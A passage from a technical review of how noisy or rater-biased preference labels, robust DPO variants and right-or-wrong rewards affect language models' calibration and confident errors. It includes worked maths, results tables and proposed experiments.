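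$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rDPO}}}{dz}=-\left(\sigma(-z)+\frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\right)$$

The second term doesn't depend on the margin. With $\varepsilon=0.2$ it is one third, so however well the model already fits a label, training still pushes at least two thirds as hard as ordinary DPO does at the start. Ordinary DPO's push fades as the margin grows. If a fact appears in only one pair and its label is wrong, no other label cancels the constant push, and rDPO drives the model towards the false answer harder than DPO would.

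Flipped labels weaken a preference that many pairs share. Smoothing has the same average effect as flipping another fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels, so it weakens the preference further. The unbiased correction restores the preference to its original strength. Given enough data and a flip rate below 50%, neither correction changes which answer the model prefers.

### A correction for random flips can strengthen a shared bias

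In the earlier example of systematic noise, raters chose a hedged true answer over a confident false one only 42% of the time. Suppose a developer assumes that 20% of the labels are random flips and applies the unbiased correction. The correction infers the original preference from the recorded one:

$$p=\frac{p'-\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}=\frac{0.42-0.2}{0.6}=0.37$$

Robust DPO's correction implies that careful raters would prefer the true answer even less often than the recorded labels indicate. With $\beta=0.1$, a model that starts with equal probability on the two answers would end with 99.6% on the false one, compared with 96% under ordinary DPO. Label smoothing would result in 87%, because it weakens every preference, including wrong ones.

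The correction fails when most raters share a mistake, because it treats the correct minority labels as errors. Changing $\varepsilon$ doesn't fix this as long as it stays below 50%, since the correction still keeps the majority's choice and only changes how strongly the model learns it.

### Losses that discount disputed pairs

Another group of methods gives less weight to labels that the model strongly disputes, or that seem fragile in some other way. Symmetric losses do this through the shape of the loss. A loss is symmetric if its values for a label and the opposite label always add up to the same constant, $\ell(z)+\ell(-z)=K$. With a random flip rate of $\eta$, the average loss becomes

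$$(1-\eta)\,\ell(z)+\eta\,\ell(-z)=(1-2\eta)\,\ell(z)+\eta K$$

Flips therefore scale the loss down and add a constant, without moving its minimum. Unlike rDPO, the method doesn't require the flip rate. One example is the sigmoid loss, $\ell(z)=\sigma(-z)$, whose gradient is largest when the margin is zero and close to zero when the margin strongly contradicts the label.

*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* notes that symmetric losses preserve the ranking of answers but can't recover the underlying probabilities. Suppose a share $p$ of the labels favours one answer. The average loss is then $(2p-1)\,\ell(z)+(1-p)K$, where $z$ is the margin for that answer and $K$ is the constant sum $\ell(z)+\ell(-z)$. For any $p$ above 50%, minimising this means making $\ell(z)$ as small as possible. With the sigmoid loss, the margin therefore grows without limit,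 even if only 51% of the labels favour the answer. Ordinary DPO has a finite optimum if the data include both kinds of label. The sigmoid loss tolerates random flips partly because its optimum doesn't depend on the size of the majority, which is information a calibrated model needs.

The ramp loss, another symmetric loss, stops changing once the scaled margin reaches 1. With $\beta=0.1$, the odds can still grow by a factor of 22,000 before that point.

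ROPO combines the DPO and sigmoid losses, so a pair's effect on training first grows and then shrinks as the model's preference moves further from the label. Liang and colleagues alternate between training and dropping a fixed share of the pairs, those with the highest losses, then generate new answers to some prompts to replace the lost information.

CompassDPO applies two controls within each small batch of training pairs. After the first 30% of training, it finds pairs where the reversed label would give a much lower loss and mixes some of the reversed loss into a few of them. This is label smoothing targeted at the pairs whose labels conflict most with the model's predictions. The method also pulls the largest remaining losses in the batch towards a threshold, so that a few extreme pairs can't dominate the update.

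GAPO, Cho and colleagues' method, tests how fragile each preference is. It temporarily shifts the model's parameters in the direction that most reduces the batch's average margin, measures how far each pair's margin falls, and then restores the parameters. Pairs whose margins fall furthest get less weight. With 20% of labels randomly flipped, wrong labels ended up with 16.9% less weight than right ones after one pass through the data. Among the fifth of pairs with the lowest weights, 30.1% of labels were wrong, compared with 16.9% among the fifth with the highest. GAPO therefore picked out wrong labels better than chance, but about 70% of the labels it discounted most were correct. Its weights also depend on how far a margin falls rather than how large it is, so the loss does not stop training from widening margins that are already large.

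Methods that discount disputed labels depend on the model first learning the right pattern, so they can fail when most raters share an error, as can a reward model used to check labels. Some evidence for this comes from Cho and colleagues' tests of Dr. DPO, an earlier method that uses distributionally robust optimisation to help a model cope with differences between its training data and the preferences it should learn. Dr. DPO beat ordinary DPO at every rate of random flips they tested. But when the flips depended on length, its accuracy at a 40% flip rate was 44.9%, below chance and below ordinary DPO's 52.0%.

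### Estimating a flip probability for each pair

FA-DPO (flipping-aware DPO), the method in *When Human Preferences Flip*, estimates a separate probability $\varepsilon_i$ that the label on each pair $i$ is wrong, rather than assuming a single flip rate. It does this using logistic regression on features of the pair. The full feature set covers the answers' lengths, their probabilities under the model, and their implied scores. For each feature, the method uses the average over the two answers and the absolute difference between them.

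The language model first learns from the data for a while, since networks tend to pick up general patterns before they memorise wrong labels. The researchers use that partly trained model to fit the flip estimates, then alternate between updating the estimates and updating the language model. The loss on a pair is

$$-\log\big((1-\varepsilon_i)\,p_i+\varepsilon_i\,(1-p_i)\big),\qquad p_i=\sigma(z_i)$$

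where $p_i$ is the model's probability that the labelled answer is really better. The expression in brackets is the probability of seeing the recorded label, whether because the answer is better and the label is right, or because it is worse and the label is wrong.

The table shows how strongly each loss pushes the margin up at four scaled margins. Every row except the last uses a flip rate of 20%. A negative number means training pulls the margin down.

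| Loss | Margin −2 | Margin 0 | Margin 2 | Margin 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| cDPO | 0.68 | 0.30 | −0.08 | −0.19 |
| rDPO | 1.21 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Sigmoid loss | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| FA-DPO | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| FA-DPO, flip probability of 90% | −0.10 | −0.40 | −0.43 | −0.05 |

With FA-DPO, a pair has no effect on training if its flip probability is 50%, and above 50% the model is trained towards the opposite label. No other loss in the table can reverse a label. Below 50%, however, FA-DPO always pushes the margin up, so like ordinary DPO it doesn't limit how large a single pair's margin can grow.

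Letting the language model learn first raised reward accuracy on HH_Golden with 20% flips from 77.0–85.0% to 96.8–98.6%, depending on how often the two parts alternated. The order matters because a flipped preference and a genuine one can look the same in the data, and the estimator needs a reasonably accurate language model to tell them apart.

The test also suited FA-DPO because a logistic model generated the flips from the same family of features that FA-DPO uses. The researchers made the task harder by giving the estimator only the length features, but length still helped cause the flips. Real errors may depend on things that none of the features measure, such as whether a rater knows the subject.

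The features pose a further problem when raters are biased towards confident wording, because they don't indicate which answer in a pair is longer or more probable. Even if hedging were added as a feature in the same form, a hedged truth paired with a confident falsehood would look the same as a hedged falsehood paired with a confident truth. In the earlier example, raters were wrong on 58% of the first kind of pair and 26% of the second, but the estimator would give both the average, about 42%. Raters preferred the truth in 42% of the first kind of pair, so correcting with the estimated rate would give an inferred preference for the truth of (0.42 − 0.42) / 0.16, or zero. This would imply that careful raters always prefer the confident falsehood. To avoid this, the flip estimate would have to depend on which answer is hedged and which one the label favours.

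### How much do the robust losses help?

The table compares the methods with no flipped labels and at the highest flip rate in each experiment. "New method" means the one each paper proposes, which is the sigmoid loss, CompassDPO, GAPO or FA-DPO.

| Data, flips and measure | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | ROPO | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, 40% random, win rate | 84.5 → 79.6 | 84.3 → 79.7 | 84.4 → 79.7 | 86.3 → 81.2 | Sigmoid: 85.8 → 82.1 |
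| UltraFeedback, 40% random, win rate | 60.3 → 55.5 | 60.2 → 54.4 | 60.4 → 55.2 | 62.9 → 58.4 | Sigmoid: 63.3 → 60.7 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, 30% random, win rate | 44.2 → 41.8 | 45.3 → 42.7 | 46.5 → 43.0 | – | CompassDPO: 59.9 → 55.1 |
| HH-RLHF, 40% random, reward accuracy | 63.3 → 57.0 | – | – | – | GAPO: 66.8 → 59.8 |
| HH-RLHF, 40% by length, reward accuracy | 63.3 → 52.0 | – | – | – | GAPO: 66.8 → 52.0 |
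| UltraFeedback, 40% by features, reward accuracy | 68.2 → 51.9 | 67.2 → 53.9 | 70.1 → 47.7 | 70.8 → 54.1 | FA-DPO: 73.1 → 70.8 |
| HH_Golden, 40% by features, reward accuracy | 98.9 → 58.6 | 99.2 → 60.9 | 96.8 → 56.8 | 98.8 → 62.0 | FA-DPO: 99.6 → 98.8 |

In the Llama experiments with random flips, neither cDPO nor rDPO beat ordinary DPO by more than 0.1 points at any flip rate, even though the researchers gave rDPO the true rate. There are two likely reasons. All three losses lead to the same ranking of answers when flips are random and data are plentiful, and the models made only one pass through the data, so they had little time to memorise wrong labels.

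The sigmoid loss did better, but more than half of its lead over DPO at 40% flips was already there with no flips. On UltraFeedback, for example, it led by 3.0 points with no flips and 5.2 points at 40%. Errors in the original labels could explain the lead without flips, or the loss may suit these data. The averages come from ten sets of sampled answers, apparently without retraining the models, so they don't measure how much the results would vary between training runs.

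Robust losses had a bigger advantage in a separate test on pairs of handwritten digits, where the larger digit usually won. With 40% of labels flipped, a network trained on the standard logistic loss ranked 58.3% of new pairs correctly, compared with 68.8% for the sigmoid loss and 70.8% for the ramp loss. Without flips, the three were within 2.4 points of one another. The network made 100 passes through 10,000 pairs, which gave it far more opportunity to memorise wrong labels. Robust losses may therefore matter most when developers train repeatedly on the same data.

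CompassDPO's large lead also has little to do with the added flips. Its win rate was 15.7 points above DPO's without flips and 13.3 points above it with 30% flips. Most of the safety gap between the two methods was also present without flips. Flipping 30% of the labels raised the share of answers that a safety classifier flagged as unsafe from 57.1% to 69.1% for DPO and from 13.0% to 22.1% for CompassDPO.

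The larger models that Liu and colleagues trained without added flips suggest that a "robust" loss can score better because it trains the model harder. Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers 26.6% of the time after DPO, 37.9% after cDPO and 6.6% after rDPO. This ordering matches how strongly each loss increases margins, since cDPO's smoothing holds them down and rDPO's unbiased correction keeps increasing them. Harder training may help a model refuse dangerous requests, but it risks making the model overconfident about facts.

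GAPO outperformed the other methods on clean labels but was not clearly more robust to flips. Cho and colleagues tuned Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback with GAPO and with SimPO, a method similar to DPO that doesn't use a reference model. GAPO won 35.7% of comparisons on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark with the original labels and 27.8% with 20% of labels flipped at random. SimPO's win rate fell slightly less, from 32.1% to 25.1%. With length-dependent flips, GAPO reached 63.3% accuracy against DPO's 51.7% at a 10% flip rate, but it had no advantage at 40%.

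FA-DPO is the exception, because its lead over DPO grew sharply as more labels were flipped. With 40% of UltraFeedback labels flipped, its accuracy was 78.9% for Llama-3.1-8B and 78.5% for Mistral-7B, compared with 65.0% and 62.1% for DPO. For Pythia-1B on UltraFeedback, its accuracy was higher with 40% of labels flipped (70.8%) than with 10% (67.2%), perhaps because flips are easier to identify when there are more of them. These are the best results for any robust loss here, and they come from the test whose errors most closely matched the method's assumptions.

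The same experiments show the weakness of a uniform correction. With 10% or 20% content-dependent flips, rDPO was more accurate than DPO on both datasets. With 40%, rDPO was less accurate than DPO on both and fell below chance on UltraFeedback.

### Changing the loss or cleaning the data

Removing or correcting suspect pairs is an alternative to changing the loss. Gao and colleagues used their gold reward model to measure the score gap between the responses in each pair, converted the gap into a probability with the Bradley-Terry formula, and removed pairs below a threshold. At a threshold of 80%, the filter discarded more than half of the pairs but still improved win rates at every noise rate they tested for stochastic and Gaussian noise. At very high thresholds, the loss of data outweighed the gain in quality.

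Filtering didn't help against random flips, because the share of wrong labels among the remaining pairs stayed the same. The filter evidently used the size of the score gap without checking whether the label agreed with the gap's direction. Checking the direction would have found every flip in this experiment, since the gold reward model defined which labels were right. In practice nobody has such a model, so even the successful results relied on unusually good information.

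ROPO filters by the training loss and needs no external reward model. Liang and colleagues report that its win rate fell by at most 4% when 40% of labels were artificially flipped, across three datasets and two 7-billion-parameter models. The Llama experiments in the table used only ROPO's loss, without its filtering or new answers, and the win rate fell by 4.5 points on UltraFeedback and 5.1 points on HH-RLHF. The filtering may therefore add only a little stability, though the models, data and judges differed.

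Discarding data can also lower accuracy. Cho and colleagues ranked ordinary training pairs by GAPO's fragility measure and trained SimPO on different subsets. Training on the least fragile 30% gave 62.1% accuracy on new pairs, slightly better than the 61.0% from a random 30%. But a random 50% gave 66.5%, so having more pairs mattered more than choosing stable ones. At every subset size, the most fragile pairs produced larger margins than the stable ones but no higher accuracy, so a larger margin doesn't show that a model has learned the preferences better.

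Filtering and robust losses are both limited because they usually depend on how well a label fits a model's scores. Checking the facts adds information that the other labels don't contain. Chaduvula and colleagues used fact checks to reverse labels that favoured a false answer over a true one, which lowered the hallucination rate in all five models they tested. For errors that most raters share, outside information of this kind is more promising than any loss that relies on the labels alone.

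### Do better scores mean fewer confident errors?

A model's win rate can change independently of how well it has learned the preferences. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, a DPO model trained on UltraFeedback with 40% flips ranked only 51.9% of test pairs correctly, barely above chance, yet a judge preferred its answers over those of the SFT model 64.4% of the time. On HH_Golden with 10% flips, DPO still ranked 93.5% of pairs correctly, but its win rate fell from 87.0% to 34.1%. A judge may respond to an answer's fluency, length or tone, none of which depends on its facts being right.

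Reward accuracy measures the effect of wrong labels more directly, but like the accuracy figures in Im and Li's experiments, it reveals little about confidence. A model that raises the odds of the right answer by 10% scores the same as one that raises them a millionfold.

In the Llama experiments, the win rates of cDPO and rDPO never differed by more than 1.3 points, even though cDPO stops increasing the margin at a fixed point and rDPO keeps increasing it. The two models might have differed much more in accuracy and average confidence on factual questions, which the runs did not record.

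## Does overconfidence appear even when the labels are right?

Overconfidence can appear even when the labels are right. In two experiments, researchers checked preference pairs against an answer key, so raters' liking for confident wording did not affect the labels. After DPO on these pairs, one model caught fewer of its own errors. The other was already almost certain of its multiple-choice answers and became slightly more certain. The training objective, the way tests award marks, and training on true but unfamiliar examples can each encourage overconfidence, but nobody has yet measured all three contributions in a single experiment.

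### Three training methods, one answer key

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, trained three copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small chat model, on the same seven tasks. In four tasks, the model had to choose a label, such as the topic of a news story. The other three were GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and TriviaQA with and without supporting documents. The researchers trained one copy with SFT, another with DPO and the third with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same prompt. In this study, GRPO gave each answer a reward of 1 if it was correct and 0 if it wasn't.

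For the label tasks, each DPO pair used the dataset's correct label as the preferred answer and a random wrong label as the rejected one. For maths and trivia, the preferred answer was one the model had generated that matched the answer key, and the rejected answer was an empty string. The preference labels were therefore as reliable as the benchmarks' answer keys.

For the label tasks, confidence was the probability of the chosen label divided by the total probability of all permitted labels. For maths and trivia, the researchers asked the model whether its answer was correct and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". The table's last two columns average the four label tasks, with mean confidence calculated from the paper's results for ten confidence bins.

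| Model | Accuracy, all tasks | ECE, all tasks | AUROC, all tasks | Accuracy, label tasks | Mean confidence, label tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 | 82.0% | 98.5% |
| SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 | 88.7% | 88.2% |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 | 85.5% | 99.4% |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 | 87.5% | 99.4% |

Xie and colleagues write that GRPO and DPO made confidence less reliable, but ECE fell with both. They attribute the fall to higher accuracy, which narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy without curing the overconfidence. Results on the label tasks support this explanation. AUROC hardly changed with GRPO and fell by 0.021 with DPO. Almost all of that drop came from GSM8K, where AUROC went from 0.773 to 0.629. The average over the other six tasks was 0.812 before DPO and 0.811 after it.

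Training on correct labels with DPO or GRPO didn't remove the model's existing overconfidence, whereas SFT on the same material nearly did. The experiment doesn't show whether DPO on correct labels would make a calibrated model overconfident, because the starting model was already overconfident. Its developers had finished its training with reinforcement learning, and its confidence was 98.5%, which left almost no room for an increase.

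On TriviaQA without documents, by contrast, DPO removed the average overconfidence but made the model's confidence too extreme in both directions. Before training, average confidence was 72% and accuracy was 54%. After DPO, both were 53%. ECE was still 0.172 because nearly every individual judgement was close to 0 or 100%. In the half of the answers with the highest confidence, the model was 100% sure throughout, but accuracy ranged from 62% to 90% across the bins. In one of the low bins, it gave answers almost no chance of being right, but 27% of them were right.

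### Repair with the model's own correct answers

Xie and colleagues present their SFT run as a repair that developers could add at the end of training, because the starting model had already been through reinforcement learning. For maths, they sampled several solutions from the model and kept the first one that reached the right answer. Training on these solutions raised accuracy from 92.5% to 94.6%, while training on the solutions supplied with GSM8K lowered it to 83.1%. The SFT data also included right and wrong answers with the correct verdict on each, to train the model to judge its own work.

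The repaired model's confidence was more useful than the original's in a test where the system looked up documents only if confidence fell below a threshold. With the threshold at 0.7, the repaired model looked up documents for 58% of trivia questions and got 95% of the accuracy gain from looking them up every time. For the original model, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased lookups only from 25% to 31% of questions, because few of its confidence scores lay between those values.

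However, Xie and colleagues tested the model on the same seven tasks it had trained on. SFT may have taught it how often it is right on these kinds of questions, which wouldn't necessarily carry over to others. Accuracy on trivia without documents also fell from 54.2% to 52.5%.

### A model that flags fewer of its errors

Nikazad and Ramanujan (2026), in *Forward versus Backward*, trained LLaMA 3.1 8B-Instruct with DPO and tested whether it could recognise its own mistakes on GSM8K problems. The model solved a problem, then checked its answer and gave a verdict of PASS or FAIL. They trained one copy on pairs of solutions, preferring the correct one, and another on pairs of checks, preferring the one with the correct verdict. They sampled up to five solutions to each of 2,000 problems to get one right and one wrong.

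They judged solutions only by whether the final number matched the key, and checks only by whether the verdict was right, without examining the steps. A preferred solution could reach the right number by faulty reasoning, and a preferred check could give the right verdict without finding the mistake. But these flaws have no obvious connection with confident wording, and the labels were correct about what they were meant to measure.

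The tests covered 350 problems for the original model and the model trained on solutions, and 250 for the model trained on checks. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Model | Accuracy | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 83.1% | 67.8% (40 of 59) | 13.4% (39 of 291) |
| DPO on solutions | 86.6% | 44.7% (21 of 47) | 10.2% (31 of 303) |
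| DPO on checks | 83.6% | 46.3% (19 of 41) | 4.3% (9 of 209) |

Both drops in the share of errors flagged are a little more than twice their standard errors, so they are probably real, but their sizes are uncertain. The model trained on solutions made 12 fewer errors than the original model, and those may have been the easy ones to spot. But even if the original model had flagged all 12, removing them would lower its share of errors flagged only to 60%.

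The two copies seem to have changed in different ways. The one trained on checks flagged fewer answers, both right and wrong, and its flags were correct more often (68% of the time, up from 51%). The signal detection measure d′ shows how well a model tells right answers from wrong ones, separately from how readily it flags them. It was 1.57 before DPO and 1.62 after DPO on checks, so that copy became more lenient without getting worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. After DPO on solutions, d′ was 1.14, which suggests that the other copy did get somewhat worse, though a drop of that size could be due to chance.

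Nikazad and Ramanujan suggest that preference tuning makes a model more confident in its outputs. The mix of verdicts in the training data could also explain the second copy's leniency. The original model solved most problems correctly, so PASS may have been the preferred verdict in most pairs, though the paper doesn't report the proportion. If it was, training would teach the model to pass answers more readily even if every label were correct.

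### Why correct labels can reward certainty

Suppose a model faces many yes-or-no questions that it can't tell apart, and the true answer is "yes" for 70% of them. Every label in the training data is right. The calibrated response is to give "yes" a probability $p$ of 0.7. SFT minimises

$$-0.7\ln p-0.3\ln(1-p)$$

which is lowest at exactly $p=0.7$. A right-or-wrong reward pays 1 whenever the sampled answer is correct, so the average reward is

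$$0.7p+0.3(1-p)=0.3+0.4p$$

and is highest at $p=1$. The penalty for leaving the reference model is the only restraint. From a 50/50 start, the optimal odds of "yes" are $e^{0.4/\beta}$, and with the penalty weight of 0.001 that Xie and colleagues used, that is $e^{400}$. DPO amplifies the 70/30 split just as it amplifies a split vote among raters, and at their $\beta$ of 0.05 the odds come to about 23 million to one.

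The uncertainty here lies in what the model can infer about the questions. The labels are already correct, so cleaning them can't change the result.

Xie and colleagues make the same argument in general terms. They say that SFT trains a model to match the frequencies in its data, while reinforcement learning and DPO train it to exploit whatever earns reward or wins comparisons. This describes the objectives correctly, but matching the training data calibrates a model only on questions like those in the data. In the Tülu 3 series, for example, confident errors rose after SFT as well as after the last stage, which used a right-or-wrong reward.

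Reinforcement learning doesn't always produce overconfidence either. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained Qwen3-4B to predict the probability that switching off a gene would strongly affect a cell. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual outcome, so the expected reward was highest when the stated probability matched the true one. The model's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.04 or less with two standard algorithms, PPO and RLOO, but 0.29 with GRPO, although accuracy was about the same.

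The difference comes from how GRPO scales rewards. It takes each answer's reward, subtracts the average for all answers sampled for that prompt, and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose an event's true probability is 0.7 and the model has sampled two predictions, 0.7 and 0.9. The 0.9 prediction gets a slightly higher reward if the event happens but a much lower one if it doesn't, so its average reward is lower. Dividing by the standard deviation makes these two gaps the same size. The 0.9 prediction then gets +1 in 70% of cases and −1 in 30%, for an average of +0.4, compared with −0.08 without the division. GRPO therefore reinforces the overconfident prediction. Removing the division reduced ECE to 0.036.

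That experiment rewarded stated probabilities. Under an ordinary right-or-wrong reward, certainty pays whether or not the algorithm includes this step.

### Tests that give no credit for "I don't know"

When a benchmark gives one point for a correct answer and zero otherwise, a model that is 10% sure of an answer scores 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by saying "I don't know". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that this scoring helps explain why hallucination survives post-training. They reviewed ten influential benchmarks for the version published in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), and found only one that gave even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty.

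Their comparison of two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, shows the effect on rankings. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, so it ranks first if only accuracy counts. When the prompt explained that only correct answers would earn credit, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong, with no change to its training.

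A second test gives better evidence of overconfidence than one where models guess because they were asked to. Kalai and colleagues told Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 that abstaining would earn 75% of the credit for a correct answer, or 90% in another run. In both runs, all four would have scored higher by declining every question, because they answered when their chance of being right was too low to justify it.

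This shows overconfidence in leading models of the time, but not that benchmarks caused it. Kalai and colleagues plausibly argue that developers choose data, architectures and algorithms with benchmark scores in mind, but didn't train the same model under two scoring rules to measure the effect.

Preference data can contain the same incentive even when every label is correct. In Xie and colleagues' trivia pairs, a correct answer was always preferred to an empty string, but no pair included an empty string preferred to a false answer. A model trained on these pairs learns only that answering is better than not answering. A reward of 0 for both wrong answers and abstentions has the same effect.

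Kalai and colleagues also show that some hallucination begins in pretraining, even on error-free text. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, their theory predicts that the pretrained model will get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. The number of facts that appear once indicates how many are missing from the data, and a model can't work out a missing birthday from a pattern. The model can still be calibrated, however. If it spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, almost any date it produces will be false, though it assigned each one a low probability. Later training can make the model confident in those guesses.

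### True examples the model doesn't know

Lin and colleagues' *FLAME* experiments suggested that supervised fine-tuning can encourage guessing even when every example is true. According to Kalai and colleagues, Gekhman and colleagues found in 2024 that fine-tuning on new information can reduce hallucination at first and increase it later.

Suppose a model knows 60 of 100 birthdays and trains on all 100. For the 60, it learns to state what it knows. For the other 40, it can lower its loss only by memorising the dates, and it may also learn to give a specific date when it has no basis for one. That habit carries over to new people, whose birthdays it hasn't memorised. The delay that Gekhman and colleagues found would make sense if early training mostly taught the model to use what it already knew, and the unfamiliar facts took longer to learn. Training on a model's own correct answers, as in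 the repair above, should avoid much of the problem, because the model could already produce them.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

Researchers could separate the effects of label noise from those of the training objective by changing only the labels. They would take questions with known answers and write a true and a false answer to each, both in a plain and a hedged version. Pairing each true version with each false one gives four kinds of pair in equal numbers. They would then train copies of one model on the same pairs, with the same settings and number of steps but different labels.

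| Labels | Pairs in which the true answer wins | Pairs in which the plain answer wins, when only one is hedged |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 100% | 50% |
| 20% flipped at random | 80% | 50% |
| 20% flipped, always towards a plain falsehood over a hedged truth | 80% | 90% |
| 20% flipped, always towards a hedged falsehood over a plain truth | 80% | 10% |

The last three rows have the same error rate, so any difference among them must come from the direction of the errors. The first row shows what preference tuning does without noise. The starting model should be reasonably calibrated, so that its confidence has room to rise. Another copy of that model, trained by SFT on the true answers for the same number of steps, would show how much of any rise comes from extra training of any kind.

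The researchers would need to measure accuracy and confidence separately, on facts that don't appear in the training pairs. They would record mean confidence, confident errors and AUROC, using token probabilities, stated percentages and hedges to gauge confidence. They should also have every copy score the same fixed set of answers, as Tan and colleagues did. With 10,000 test questions, the difference between confident-error rates of 7% and 8% has a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points, but the researchers would need several training runs per row to rule out variation between runs as the cause.

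If confidence exceeded accuracy by the same amount in every row, the objective would be the main cause of overconfidence. If it exceeded accuracy only in the third row, the main cause would be biased labels. Random flips might even lower confidence, as they did for an ordinary classifier in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026). The classifier's mean confidence was 6.6 points above its accuracy with clean labels, but 4.6, 12.3 and 24.3 points below it with 10%, 20% and 40% of labels flipped at random. Each figure for flipped labels comes from a single run, and the final adjustment of the probabilities also used corrupted labels, which could account for part of the fall.

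A search found no study that ran the full experiment on preference tuning, though several ran parts of it. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) compares clean, random and targeted flips, but measures how far each model departs from one trained on clean labels. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tests flips tied to an irrelevant feature only in simulation. Its language model experiment uses random flips and measures win rates. Huang and colleagues measured accuracy and calibration, but compared two different datasets.

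Chaduvula and colleagues came closest on factual errors, because they trained models on the same answers with original and corrected labels. Measuring those models' confidence on a fixed set of answers would supply one of the missing comparisons without new training.

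## How can calibration be kept or restored?

Developers can change the labels, change what training rewards, or adjust the finished model. The largest improvements in calibration have come from comparing a model's confidence with known correct answers, either during reinforcement learning or in a short round of fine-tuning afterwards. These methods work best on questions like those in training, and a better calibrated model may still give the same wrong answers. Training on the full split of raters' votes keeps information that is lost when the votes are reduced to a single label, but the main test of this used models that judge answers, not chat models.

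### Keeping the split vote

In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) trained judge models to predict how raters' votes split, instead of reducing the votes to one winner. Given a prompt and two answers, the judge outputs the probability that a randomly chosen rater would prefer the second answer.

One study compared two ways of using 50,000 votes to train a judge model. The first collected ten votes on each of 5,000 pairs and used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to teach the judge to state the share of votes that went to the second answer. The other collected one vote on each of 50,000 pairs and used reinforcement learning. The reward was $1-(p-y)^2$, where $p$ is the judge's stated probability and $y$ is 1 if the vote went to the second answer and 0 if it didn't. A single vote doesn't show how voters would split on a pair, but over many similar pairs the average reward is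 highest when $p$ matches the share of votes for the second answer.

| Judge | Training | Mean squared error against the vote split | Agreement with the majority | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | None | 0.126 | 77.7% | 0.118 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Ten votes per pair, SFT | 0.097 | 83.1% | 0.097 |
| Gemma-2-9B | One vote per pair, reinforcement learning | 0.076 | 87.1% | 0.088 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | None | 0.182 | 67.2% | 0.185 |
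| Qwen-2.5-7B | Ten votes per pair, SFT | 0.114 | 82.6% | 0.134 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | One vote per pair, reinforcement learning | 0.089 | 85.8% | 0.102 |

Single votes on many pairs gave better results than repeated votes on fewer pairs. Li and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of prompts, but the two runs also used different training methods, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variety.

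Gemini-2.5-Flash generated the votes, using a random persona for each, so the splits only simulate human disagreement. On separate pairs that three people had judged, the Gemma judge trained on single votes agreed with the human majority 73% of the time, compared with 66% for GPT-4. This comparison doesn't test whether the judge's probabilities match how people split.

Even a judge that perfectly predicts how raters split wouldn't guarantee a calibrated chat model. If it predicts a 60/40 split, DPO can use that as a soft label, with the loss $-0.6\log\sigma(\beta m)-0.4\log\sigma(-\beta m)$. Like label smoothing, this stops the margin $m$ at a fixed point, but a small $\beta$ can still turn the split into near-certainty. Soft labels also preserve raters' shared mistakes along with their disagreements. If 58% of raters prefer a confident falsehood, the judge will predict 58%, and the label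 will favor the falsehood.

### Rewarding honest confidence

A right-or-wrong reward pays as much for a lucky guess as for a well-founded answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state its confidence $q$, from 0 to 1, along with each answer, and changed the reward to

$$R = c-(q-c)^2$$

where $c$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The squared term is the Brier score, a long-established way of grading probability forecasts. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right.

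| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.45 |
| 70% | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.45 |
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 |

If an answer has probability $p$ of being right and the model states confidence $q$, the average reward is $p^2-(q-p)^2$. The second term is zero only when $q=p$, so the model gets the highest average reward for a given answer by stating its confidence honestly. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper. The first term grows with $p$, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

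The bonus for correctness matters because, with the Brier penalty alone, an honest answer with 70% confidence would receive an average penalty of 0.21, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would receive none. The logarithmic score is also proper, but its penalty has no upper limit, and Damani and colleagues point out that adding the same bonus to it doesn't guarantee an incentive to be correct. An honest answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right would average below zero, so a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence, which scores zero, would do better.

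The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from more than one paragraph. In two thirds of the examples, they removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. They trained another copy of the model on maths problems.

| Training data | Test data | Accuracy, ordinary reward | Accuracy, Brier reward | ECE, ordinary reward | ECE, Brier reward |
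|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| HotpotQA | Six other datasets | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.46 | 0.21 |
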